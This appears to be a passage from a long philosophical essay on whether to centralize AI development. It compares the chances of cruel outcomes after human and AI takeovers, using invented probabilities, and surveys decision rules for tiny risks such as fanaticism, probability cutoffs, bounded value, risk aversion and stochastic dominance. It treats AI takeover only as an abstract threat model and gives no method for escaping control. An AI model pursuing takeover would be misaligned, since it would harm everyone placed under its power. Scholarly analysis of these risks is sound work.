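- an AI takeover is nearly as likely as a human one to end in cruelty, or more likely, and centralizing removes much more AI-takeover risk than it adds human-takeover risk;
- the project includes all the major powers, or leaves outsiders secure enough that they don't race, steal or attack;
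- several people with different backgrounds must agree to any dangerous use of the AI, and can physically stop one another;
- separate projects would probably lose their models to people much crueller than those who would run the merged one.

The risk of cruelty counts against centralizing if:

- human rulers are many times likelier than AI systems to be cruel, and the merger makes a human takeover more likely;
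- one person can override the project's other leaders, or all of them owe their positions to the same movement;
- rival powers would usually manage to stop a cruel one or shelter its victims;
- the merger provokes a race that raises the risks of both human and AI takeover.

People deciding whether to centralize AI development don't know in advance whether the project would be accountable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accountable project would lower the total chance of a cruel outcome from 0.060% to 0.030%, while an unaccountable one would raise it to 0.188%. Centralizing would then lower the chance only if the project was at least 81% likely to be accountable. The threshold is high because an unaccountable project would add more risk than an accountable one would remove, so a supporter would need to be fairly confident about the project's design before agreeing to centralize. *Safety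 Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly warns that a careless or poorly protected project could damage national security more than the status quo does.

Davidson and Hadshar think the difference between having one project and having several is smaller than the difference between good and bad versions of either. One commenter concluded from this that outsiders may have more influence over who can veto the project's decisions than over whether it exists. In the commenter's view, a president and a few close advisers would probably decide whether to centralize, but they would leave the details to lower-level officials, who are easier to reach and have more time to listen.

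## When giving weight to tiny probabilities becomes fanatical

The calculation so far gives a cruel outcome its full weight, however improbable it is. If a large enough K can make up for even the smallest probability, a one-in-a-trillion chance could decide how the world develops AI. Philosophers call this reasoning fanaticism, in a sense unrelated to ideological fanaticism.

### What counts as fanaticism

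Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines a version for good outcomes and a version for bad ones:

- Positive fanaticism holds that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good such that this probability of getting the larger good is better than getting the smaller one for certain.
- Negative fanaticism holds that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite loss such that it is better to suffer the smaller loss for certain than to face this probability of the larger one.

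The negative form matters most for centralization, where the worry is that avoiding a small chance of cruelty could justify almost any sacrifice.

Both definitions apply to every probability above zero, so acting on one small risk doesn't make someone a fanatic. In Russell's example, Kayla has a cough that is probably caused by an allergy, but she skips her mother's birthday party because it might be COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. Her sacrifice will probably achieve nothing, but it is ordinary caution. She would be a fanatic only if, for every probability above zero, however small, some disaster would be bad enough to keep her at home. She could consistently stay home to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone and still ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance of any disaster, however bad.

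### A mugger's promise and the possibility of hell

Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* shows how fanaticism can be exploited. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to reward him by magic the next day. Suppose the money is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, the offer is worth 100 days on average, so Pascal should hand over the wallet. If Pascal were more sceptical, the mugger could make up for it by promising more.

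In *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, the philosopher Eric Sampson presents a less fanciful case to secular longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and often work on unlikely catastrophes. He argues that trillions of people going to hell forever for rejecting the true religion would be worse than extinction, and is at least about as probable as the disasters longtermists worry about. At least 57% of people follow religions with a heaven and a hell, and he estimates that about 6% of professional philosophers believe in hell. He concludes that longtermists must either put resources into preventing damnation, for example by funding missionaries, or give up causes whose expected value is similar or lower.

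Readers of Sampson's summary disputed the probability. One replied that the popularity of a belief is evidence about human psychology and hardly any evidence about hell, so the chance that hell exists is vanishingly small. Another pointed out that we know asteroids exist and have struck Earth, but we don't know that hell exists. A third imagined a religion in which infinitely many people suffer for each sinner. Nobody believes in it, but a calculation that only multiplies stakes by probabilities would rank it above every real religion.

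Religions also contradict one another, so supporting the wrong one might send more people to hell. Sampson answers this many-gods objection by proposing that we back the likeliest religions most heavily, just as anyone would prefer a 1-in-3 chance of infinite bliss to a 1-in-10,000 chance. This works only if we can tell which religions are likelier.

Someone who worries about AI takeover can escape Sampson's dilemma by arguing that there is better evidence for takeover than for hell. Anyone whose whole case is that the stakes are enormous and the chance isn't zero can't use that defence.

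### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is difficult to reject fanaticism. In its example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving him ten years. Each further swap he offers multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

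| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 50% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | About 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks favorable, but a man who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The same reasoning applies to suffering. If a slightly lower probability of ten times as much torment is always worse, then a less than 1-in-10²¹ chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of torment is worse than a certain year of it.

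The argument has two premises. One is that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. The other is transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who accepts both must accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.

Rejecting the first premise is what they call timidity. At some point in the sequence, a timid person turns down a trade however many years the devil adds. This has odd consequences in other cases, even if it sounds sensible here. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. A version that saves 10,000 lives in 99% of wins and 999 in the rest is surely better. The next version saves 100,000 in 99% of wins and 998 in the rest. After 1,000 such changes, a win saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives 99% of the time and nobody 1% of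 the time. A timid person who prefers the original raffle to this last version has to reject one of the changes, even though each saves ten times as many lives in nearly all wins and at most one fewer in the others.

Timidity can also make a choice depend on what happens in places it doesn't affect. Suppose one project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 1,000 happy lives, while another has a 1% chance of creating a quadrillion. The second is clearly better. Now suppose that, whichever project we choose, 1,000 people will live in a distant galaxy in exactly those cases where the second project would succeed. Counting everyone, the first project gives slightly more than a 1% chance of 1,000 lives, and the second gives a 1% chance of vastly more. In some cases like this, a timid theory implies that the second project isn't better, because the tiny difference in probability outweighs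 any number of extra lives.

Rejecting transitivity avoids both recklessness and timidity. The dying man can prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last. But then his preferences form a cycle, and the devil could charge him a small fee for every trade and bring him back to his first ticket. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour rejecting transitivity, though they accept that their argument might reasonably make someone more sympathetic to it.

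Accepting fanaticism has its own problems. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximizes expected value would prefer a new ticket to any prize they could win, so they would always regret having looked at the result. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories lead to lotteries of this kind, given very weak further assumptions.

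Reckless people also come to care about infinite payoffs above everything else. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a future civilization could build a utopia but is not quite certain that infinite value is impossible. If its members were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value, and they would keep looking even as they grew surer that they would fail.

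Being unsure about fanaticism may not be enough to avoid it either. On one popular view, people should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximize expected utility across the theories they find possible. If even one of those theories sets no limit on value, their combined preferences set no limit either, even if they think that theory is very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason to reject that view.

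### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that fanaticism is the least bad option because rejecting it leads to worse problems. The paper starts with a choice about how to spend $2,000. Bed nets would certainly save one life, while speculative physics research has a minute chance of eventually bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the bed nets.

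One of them concerns scale. Suppose Anna would rather save a million lives for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. If she wouldn't make the same choice when only one life could be saved for certain, then multiplying the numbers of lives in a choice by a million can reverse her preference, even though the choice is otherwise the same. If she would always take the certain benefit, however small, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities, and she never prefers a benefit at the lower one, however large, to a benefit at the higher one, however small. Wilkinson finds both results absurd.

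In his last argument, Anna is very uncertain how much happiness and suffering there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilization. If her uncertainty is spread widely enough, saving one extra life for certain hardly changes the probability that the history of the world reaches any given total of value. A tiny chance of an enormous gain can raise that probability more, whatever the total. Few people reject the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value and a higher probability of reaching some. By that principle, the tiny chance of an enormous gain is then better than saving the life for certain.

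But if Anna studied the Indus Valley until she knew exactly how much value there was, she would go back to preferring the certain benefit, whatever she found. Because she rejects fanaticism, she has to choose the long shot today even though she knows this.

### Replies to the arguments for fanaticism

Russell rejects the general principles behind both the distant-galaxy argument and the Indus Valley argument. The distant-galaxy argument assumes that adding the same far-off lives to two options never changes which is better. Russell tests this with a lottery W, which creates 2 happy lives with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is better than either. If the principle holds, two copies of W, one here and one in another galaxy,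 must be better than X here and Y there.

Russell then adds a coin flip. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. X and Y each keep the same probabilities as before, but together they now always create as many lives as two copies of W. Two options that always produce the same number of lives can't differ in value if the number of lives is all that matters, so the principle fails.

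This doesn't refute fanaticism. Russell finds that narrower versions of the principles support it again when stronger assumptions are added. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and says that all the remaining consistent views are "very strange".

Others seek a middle position. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of these objections apply only to the less plausible alternatives to fanaticism, while others apply equally to fanaticism itself. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) concludes that rational people may take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but not the most sweeping forms of fanaticism or its opposite. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) treats the paradox as a sign that formal decision theory doesn't work when values are huge, so people can set it aside in those cases. This avoids fanaticism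 without solving the paradox, but people then need another way to decide which values are too large for the theory.

### Whether the centralization case is fanatical

In the running example, the total chance of a cruel outcome is 0.060% (about 1 in 1,700) with separate projects and 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) with one project. These are not tiny probabilities. Sampson quotes estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cleans up toxic sites, it generally aims for a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

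Feeling that a probability of 0.076% is too small to matter is weak evidence that it is, because people often judge small probabilities poorly. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, and in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

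However, centralizing creates only part of the 0.076%. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* notes that real choices usually shift chances that already exist, so the size of the shift is what matters. Here the shift is 0.016 percentage points, or 1 in 6,250, which is still larger than the cancer risks that the toxic-site rules address.

Any one person's chance of preventing a cruel outcome is far smaller. If a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the decision, their chance of preventing such an outcome is about 1 in 6 billion. But if a million such researchers acted independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them changed the decision, so it would be odd to call each of them a fanatic for trying. Wilkinson defends fanatical choices partly in this way, arguing that even very unlikely bets succeed if enough people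 make them. That defence doesn't extend to centralization itself, because the world may face that choice only once, with no later attempts to average out a bad result.

The charge of fanaticism is much stronger if someone lowers the probability of cruelty and raises K to compensate. In both columns below, cruelty is ten times as likely under a human ruler as under an AI, and all other inputs come from the running example:

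| | Running example | Tiny probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cruelty after a human takeover (s_h) | 1% | 1 in a billion |
| Chance of cruelty after an AI takeover (s_a) | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Added chance of a cruel outcome from centralizing | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 62.5 billion |
| K above which centralizing is the worse choice | 187 | 1.9 billion |

Expected value is the same in both columns, because probability multiplied by K is the same at both thresholds. But suppose someone opposed centralizing at a K of 200, then accepted that cruelty was ten million times less likely, and raised K to 2 billion to keep the same conclusion. They would be inflating the stakes to offset a lower probability, as the mugger does. One safeguard is to choose K before estimating s_h and keep it fixed when that estimate changes.

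If K has no limit, the case is fanatical even if the probabilities are not tiny. The choice then depends only on the chance of cruelty, so someone would have to choose a 0.0600% chance of cruelty over a 0.0601% chance, whatever else was at stake.

### Small, tiny and unfounded probabilities

A probability's size is separate from the strength of the evidence for it. A 1-in-1,700 chance is small, but people deal with risks of that size all the time. A one-in-a-billion chance is tiny. Even a large probability is unfounded if no evidence supports it. Someone who puts s_h at 1% because 1% sounds modest has an unfounded estimate, while the one-in-a-million estimate for asteroids rests on a record of past impacts.

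Tiny estimates are hard to justify for something as poorly understood as a takeover. Suppose someone's model gives an s_h of one in a billion, but they allow a 0.1% chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 1%. Their overall estimate should then be about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. The low estimate of s_h, 0.02%, came from four steps with chances between 5% and 20%. To reach one in a billion, each step would need a chance of about 0.6%, even after all the earlier ones had happened, and no historical or survey evidence supports chances that low.

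The same reasoning doesn't justify paying the mugger, because nobody has a serious theory on which he is 1% likely to be telling the truth. The evidence from dictators and the survey makes such theories reasonable for human cruelty, so the small estimate of s_h has some support, though the estimate of s_a has less.

Having little evidence for an estimate is a reason to consider a wide range of values, some of which may be higher than the original guess, rather than automatically lowering the estimate to zero. This uncertainty becomes a serious problem for a fanatical reasoner when different extreme outcomes favor different choices.

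### Extreme outcomes on opposite sides

Earlier, the running example set a small share of extraordinarily good futures, worth +K, against the cruel outcomes. The table below varies the invented probabilities slightly. Its last two columns show the net gain from centralizing, in units of one ordinary good future:

| Chance of cruelty under a human | Chance of cruelty under an AI | Share of no-takeover futures that are extraordinarily good | Gain at K = 1,000 | Gain at K = 1 million |
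|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | +0.07 | +40 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | +0.01 | −20 |
| 1.3% | 0.1% | 1% | +0.01 | −20 |
| 1.3% | 0.2% | 1% | +0.05 | +20 |

No evidence could distinguish these four sets of guesses. At K = 1 million, lowering the share of extraordinarily good futures from 1% to 0.7% turns a gain of 40 into a loss of 20. That swing of 60 is 2,000 times the ordinary benefit of lower takeover risk, which is about 0.03. Slightly raising the chance of human cruelty also turns the gain into a loss, and then slightly raising the chance of AI cruelty turns it back into a gain.

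Beckstead and Thomas describe this problem for people obsessed with infinite payoffs, who may have no idea what to do because an inconceivably small change in probability can be decisive. Wilkinson acknowledges that fanatics can be very sensitive to probabilities near zero, but finds this less troubling because impossible and possible differ in kind. That reply doesn't help with the guesses in the table, which differ only in degree. Sampson's advice to back the likelier extreme doesn't help either, because small errors in the guesses change which extreme is likelier.

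At K = 1,000, centralizing is the better choice in all four rows, because the ordinary benefit of 0.03 is still large enough to matter. The extreme outcomes change the size of the gain, but none of the changed guesses reverses the choice.

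## Decision rules that limit the weight of extreme outcomes

Anyone who doesn't want remote possibilities to determine every decision can replace expected value with a rule that gives extreme outcomes less weight. Because of the paradoxes of tiny probabilities, every such rule has some odd consequence. Some of these rules also don't change the choice about centralizing AI development.

The test case is the running example with its original invented numbers and no extraordinarily good futures. Centralizing raises the risk of human takeover from 5% to 7%, lowers the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 6%, and raises the total chance of a cruel outcome from 0.060% to 0.076%. Centralizing has the higher expected value when K is below the flip point of about 187, and the lower expected value when K is above it.

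### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest rule treats any probability below some cutoff as zero, however much is at stake. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this rule by arguing that people who maximize expected value can accept gambles that will almost certainly leave them "poor and on death's door". Nicholas J. J. Smith defended a similar rule in 2014.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives a harsher example than the devil's tickets. Every fifty years, Satan offers Pascal a coin flip. Heads creates an unimaginable number of happy planets, while tails causes fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth. The chance of even one heads in 20 million flips is one in a googolplex, a number with far more digits than the universe has atoms. Pascal accepts every time, but he would refuse if he ignored probabilities below a cutoff.

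In the running example, a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 drops the cruel outcome for both separate projects and a single one, so centralizing is better at every K. A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 keeps the cruel outcome in both cases and leaves the flip point at 187. A cutoff of 1 in 1,500 falls between the two probabilities, so it drops the 0.060% chance with separate projects but keeps the 0.076% chance with a single project. This lowers the flip point to about 39, so the cruel outcome has nearly five times as much weight in the comparison, even though the rule is meant to limit the weight of extreme outcomes.

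The verdict also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, as Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory*. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of cruel regime, each with a chance of 0.006% with separate projects and 0.0076% with one. Someone with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would ignore all ten, but would count them if they were treated as a single outcome. Barrington adds that people who use a cutoff become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With a cutoff of 1 in 1,000, they would sacrifice nothing to reduce the chance of cruelty from 0.09% to one in a million. They could use ignored risks to break ties, but that helps only when a safeguard requires no sacrifice.

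Pruss (2022) suggests trimming the extremes instead. This version sets a lower limit that the outcome is very unlikely to fall below, and treats anything worse as if it were exactly at the limit. It does the same for extremely good outcomes, with an upper limit. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, every cruel outcome counts as no worse than extinction, whether there is one kind or ten. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise versions of the rule, even those that let the cutoff vary with the situation, either lead to verdicts as fanatical as the ones they were meant to prevent or produce circular preferences.

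### A risk that counts only after a takeover

A cutoff can also make people disagree with their own earlier decisions. With a cutoff of 1 in 1,000, someone deciding whether to centralize ignores the 0.07% chance that a human ruler takes over and turns out cruel. If a human does take over, the chance of cruelty is 1%, ten times the cutoff, so it counts in full even though nothing about the ruler has changed. Before the takeover, the same person would start counting the risk if their estimate of *h* rose from 9% to 11%, because 1% of 11% is just above the cutoff.

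This violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, a 7% chance of the first is better than a 7% chance of the second, all else equal. Anyone who would want a safeguard against cruelty once a takeover has happened should therefore want it beforehand too.

Breaking the principle can lead to large losses. Suppose K is 1,000 and a government owns a safeguard that would make cruelty impossible after a human takeover. Before any takeover, the government ignores the risk of cruelty and would sell the safeguard for a trivial sum. After a takeover, the 1% chance of cruelty is equivalent to a loss of 10 units, and a non-cruel takeover is worth only 0.5, so the government would give up everything it had left to buy the safeguard back.

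It could avoid this by planning ahead and refusing to sell the safeguard. But under the cutoff, its only reason to refuse is the price it expects to pay later. If it instead resolved never to buy the safeguard back, it would have to keep to that even when the worst outcome was 1% likely. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, considers several ways for people who ignore small probabilities to avoid such exploitation, and concludes that the problem still makes the rule less plausible.

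Defenders can reply that the problem is that the cutoff is set so high. A cutoff of one in a billion would still let Pascal dismiss the mugger's promise, which had a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of being true, but it would keep the cruel outcome in the calculation both before and after a takeover, so it would not affect this choice. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, ignoring small probabilities does not generally undermine concern for the far future.

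Even a low cutoff can miss large combined effects if people apply it to each decision separately. A researcher with a 1-in-6-billion chance of preventing a cruel outcome would disregard that chance and do nothing, and so would a million others whose combined effect was large. Small risks also add up over time. If the world made ten independent decisions, each with a 0.076% chance of ending in cruelty, the total chance would be about 0.76%, well above even the 1-in-1,000 cutoff. Pruss proposes trimming the possible results of a whole policy rather than those of each decision.

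Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* bases the cutoff on a measure of risk other than probability, which he calls normic risk. Roughly, a possibility is remote in this sense if it would be abnormal and call for special explanation, such as a reliable safety system failing for no apparent reason. A particular number winning the lottery is unlikely but not remote. A cruel dictator probably isn't remote either, since history contains many, so this cutoff may give less reason to ignore cruelty under a human ruler than a purely numerical one does.

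### Capping the badness of outcomes

Bounded value caps how good or bad an outcome can count as, without changing the probabilities. If the cap on badness is 100, a cruel outcome that would otherwise have a K of a million is worth −100. Centralizing then gains 0.030 from lower takeover risk and loses 0.016 from the added chance of cruelty, so it is still worthwhile. If the cap is 1,000, the loss is 0.160 and centralizing is no longer worthwhile. For anyone who thinks the uncapped K is enormous, the decision depends only on whether the cap is above or below 187.

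One way to defend a particular cap is to use the gamble that expresses K. If the chance of a cruel future is 0.9%, the gamble is better than certain extinction under a cap of 100 but worse under a cap of 1,000. Someone with a firm view about that gamble has a reason for their cap that doesn't depend on their view of centralizing.

The limit also has to apply to good outcomes. If 1% of futures without a takeover were extraordinarily good, worth 10,000 units each, centralizing would gain about 2 units by making them more likely. That is over twelve times the 0.160 units it loses from cruelty under a cap of 1,000, so if only bad outcomes were capped, these extraordinarily good futures would determine the choice.

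Kosonen's main objection is that bounded value can favour options that are better for no one and worse for some, if the value of a world is, apart from the bound, the sum of how well everyone's life goes. Suppose a ruler threatens to torment 100 people. Tormenting each person has a badness of 20, but the total badness is capped at 1,000.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| What the ruler does | Torments 50 people chosen at random | Has a 60% chance of tormenting all 100 |
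| Each person's chance of torment | 50% | 60% |
| Expected badness without a cap | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Expected badness with a cap of 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

Everyone is worse off under option B, but the capped calculation prefers it, because the second fifty victims add nothing to the badness.

A smoother limit, which badness approaches but never reaches, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the first units of suffering count almost fully and later ones count less and less, so that a K of 5,000 counts as 993 and a K of 50,000 as just under 1,000. The rule would then accept ten times as much torment if that made the torment 1% less likely.

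The best reply is that the cap has the same foundations as expected value. The usual justification for expected value is a set of axioms about rational preference, including Independence and transitivity, and Kosonen notes that standard versions of these axioms require a limit on value. People who accept the axioms therefore can't treat having no limit as the default. But the axioms don't specify where the limit is, and the result in the running example depends on whether it is above 187.

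### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than expected value does. The best-known way to model this is the risk-weighted expected utility theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, which Mogensen (2024) sets out in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, *u*₁, and adds each improvement on it:

Risk-weighted value = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

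Here u₂ is the value of the next-worst outcome, P₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂, and so on. The function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. If *r* leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If *r* squares them, a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%, so worse outcomes get more weight.

Many people make choices that fit this theory but don't maximize expected value. In the Allais paradox, people tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so someone who maximizes expected value can't have both preferences. A risk-averse person can, because only the first choice puts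 a certain gain at risk.

In the running example, the outcomes from worst to best are a cruel outcome (−K), a non-cruel AI takeover (0), a non-cruel human takeover (0.5) and an ordinary good future (1). Squaring the chances of doing at least this well gives:

| Value of at least | Separate projects | Squared | One project | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.940% | 0.99880 | 99.924% | 0.99848 |
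| 0.5 | 89.95% | 0.80910 | 93.93% | 0.88228 |
| 1 | 85% | 0.72250 | 87% | 0.75690 |

The formula then becomes:

Separate projects: −K + 0.99880K + 0.80910 × 0.5 + 0.72250 × 0.5 = 0.7658 − 0.00120K

One project: −K + 0.99848K + 0.88228 × 0.5 + 0.75690 × 0.5 = 0.8196 − 0.00152K

The gain from centralizing is 0.0538 − 0.00032K, which reaches zero when K is about 168. Squaring doubles the weight of the added chance of cruelty, from 0.00016 to 0.00032, but it also raises the gain from avoiding other bad outcomes, mainly AI takeovers, from 0.030 to 0.054. These effects nearly cancel, so the K at which the gain reaches zero falls only from 187 to 168.

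More risk aversion of the same kind makes little difference. Mogensen reports that Buchak thinks it is close to the limit of what is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. Raising probabilities to a power of about 2.6 would produce that five-to-one weighting, and the flip point would still be about 158.

The shape of *r* matters much more. Suppose someone gives the worst thousandth of outcomes ten times its normal weight and treats everything else almost normally. They give nearly equal weight to the worse and better halves of outcomes, so they easily pass the five-to-one test, but their flip point is about 19. A small chance of cruelty can therefore decide the choice even for someone who is only slightly risk-averse overall.

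Buchak (2020), in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that a rational person can care about the spread of a gamble's possible outcomes as well as their average. She was replying to the philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who both argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Pettigrew also argued that expected utility theory can represent a risk-averse person's preferences after all.

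### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (*The Monist*, 2024), Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse longtermist should favour hastening human extinction instead of preventing it.

Pettigrew measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. In his long happy future, 10 billion people live such lives for a billion years. His long miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. The last column below uses a risk function that raises probabilities to the power 1.6. Someone with this attitude to risk would rather create 35 happy lives for certain than take a 50% chance of creating 100.

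| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.6% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.6 in 10 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so expected value strongly favours survival. But this function removes almost all the weight from an unlikely best outcome and adds some to an unlikely worst outcome. The miserable future therefore gets 16 times the weight of the happy one, and the function ranks extinction above survival.

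Pettigrew then argues that this could apply even to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. Someone organizing an indoor party during the COVID-19 pandemic might have to choose between better food and better air filters. If most guests are risk-averse, Pettigrew thinks the organizer should buy the filters, even if the organizer would personally take the chance. Many future people will probably be risk-averse, so anyone deciding for them should be cautious too.

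Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on the argument. He believes its conclusions must be wrong but can't say where it fails, and he presents it as a challenge to the way longtermists combine a theory of value with a theory of choice. In the running example, squaring the probabilities likewise lowers the K at which extinction becomes preferable to separate projects, from about 1,460 to about 640, though it barely changes the choice between one project and several. Both ways of developing AI carry similar risks, so risk aversion counts against both, but it doesn't count against certain extinction, which has only one possible outcome.

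### Replies to Pettigrew

Replying in the same issue of the journal, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that people can make a miserable future less likely by making a happy or middling one more likely. They could work directly against permanent totalitarianism, for example. For the same reduction in the probability of a miserable future, this is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk.

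Trying to cause extinction could also make a miserable future more likely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, which is very unlikely. The remaining methods, such as war or reckless AI development, could leave survivors in a worse world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't deny that a sufficiently risk-averse person might prefer extinction if they could simply choose it, but they argue that the realistic ways of pursuing it carry this risk.

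They also reject the idea that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. The party organizer may simply have a duty not to expose guests to serious harm without their consent. With future people, the idea may not give a consistent answer, because our choices affect who will exist. In one of their examples, a child born during your turbulent twenties would be risk-averse and face a gamble between great happiness and great unhappiness, while a different child born in your thirties would love risk and be sure of a satisfactory life. Whichever child you have, that child's attitude to risk implies that you should have had the other one.

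Mogensen raises a related objection that respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to require working out how good a gamble is for each person and then combining the results. Nobody can do that for a person who exists in only some of the outcomes, which would be true of almost everyone in the far future. A commenter on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, an online version of Pettigrew's argument, objected that utilitarians have no basic reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk.

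Another drawback of risk-weighted theory is that it can count against keeping a useful option open, which matters for any plan to keep a merger reversible. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that civilizations on two planets will both become dystopias, with a probability of 30%, or both become utopias. Utopia is worth 100 per planet and dystopia −100. A person who squares probabilities would rather have both civilizations die out. If humanity ends itself now, the other planet remains a gamble with a risk-weighted value of −2. If humanity waits, there is a 50% chance that it will be able to end the other civilization too, which this person considers an improvement. But the value of waiting is −15.5, because the added middling outcome, in which both die out, takes more weight from utopia than from dystopia.

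### Stochastic dominance

Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley relied on stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes that choosing an option is irrational only if another option stochastically dominates it.

Neither option dominates in the running example. A single merged project has a higher chance of reaching 0.5 and of reaching 1, but separate projects have a slightly higher chance of doing no worse than extinction (99.940% against 99.924%). The rule therefore permits both, whatever the value of K. If careful screening lowered s_h to 0.7% under the merged project, its chance of doing no worse than extinction would rise to 99.945%, and it would dominate.

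Tarsney shows that dominance becomes much more common once people account for their uncertainty about everything their choice doesn't affect, including happiness and suffering elsewhere in the universe. As in the Indus Valley case, this background uncertainty can make an option with a slightly higher average value more likely to reach any given total.

For centralization, suppose the background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and longer tails than a bell curve. Let its average distance from the middle be worth 200 ordinary good futures, again an invented number. One project now dominates at K = 100, and separate projects dominate at K = 1,000. Neither dominates at K = 200, because the difference in expected value is too small for this much background uncertainty.

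The rule also provides some protection against fanaticism. With this kind of background, separate projects can dominate only if the average distance exceeds the flip point. The flip point is 187 ordinary good futures in the running example, but about 1.9 billion in the version where cruelty after a human takeover has a one-in-a-billion chance. Someone whose background uncertainty lies between those figures might have to act on the 1% risk but could still ignore the one-in-a-billion risk. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* suggests that our uncertainty about value in the universe is extreme, so it is hard to judge how much protection the rule provides.

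Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to say that neither option is better whenever neither dominates the other, and would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected value breaks down. If a project gave a 99% chance of an excellent future and a 1% chance of one slightly worse than the alternative, most people would think the project was better than the alternative, not merely permissible. Tarsney can answer that background uncertainty settles many such cases. This answer helps less if someone cares only about what happens to humanity, because uncertainty about the value of distant civilizations is then irrelevant.

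### Uncertainty about moral theories

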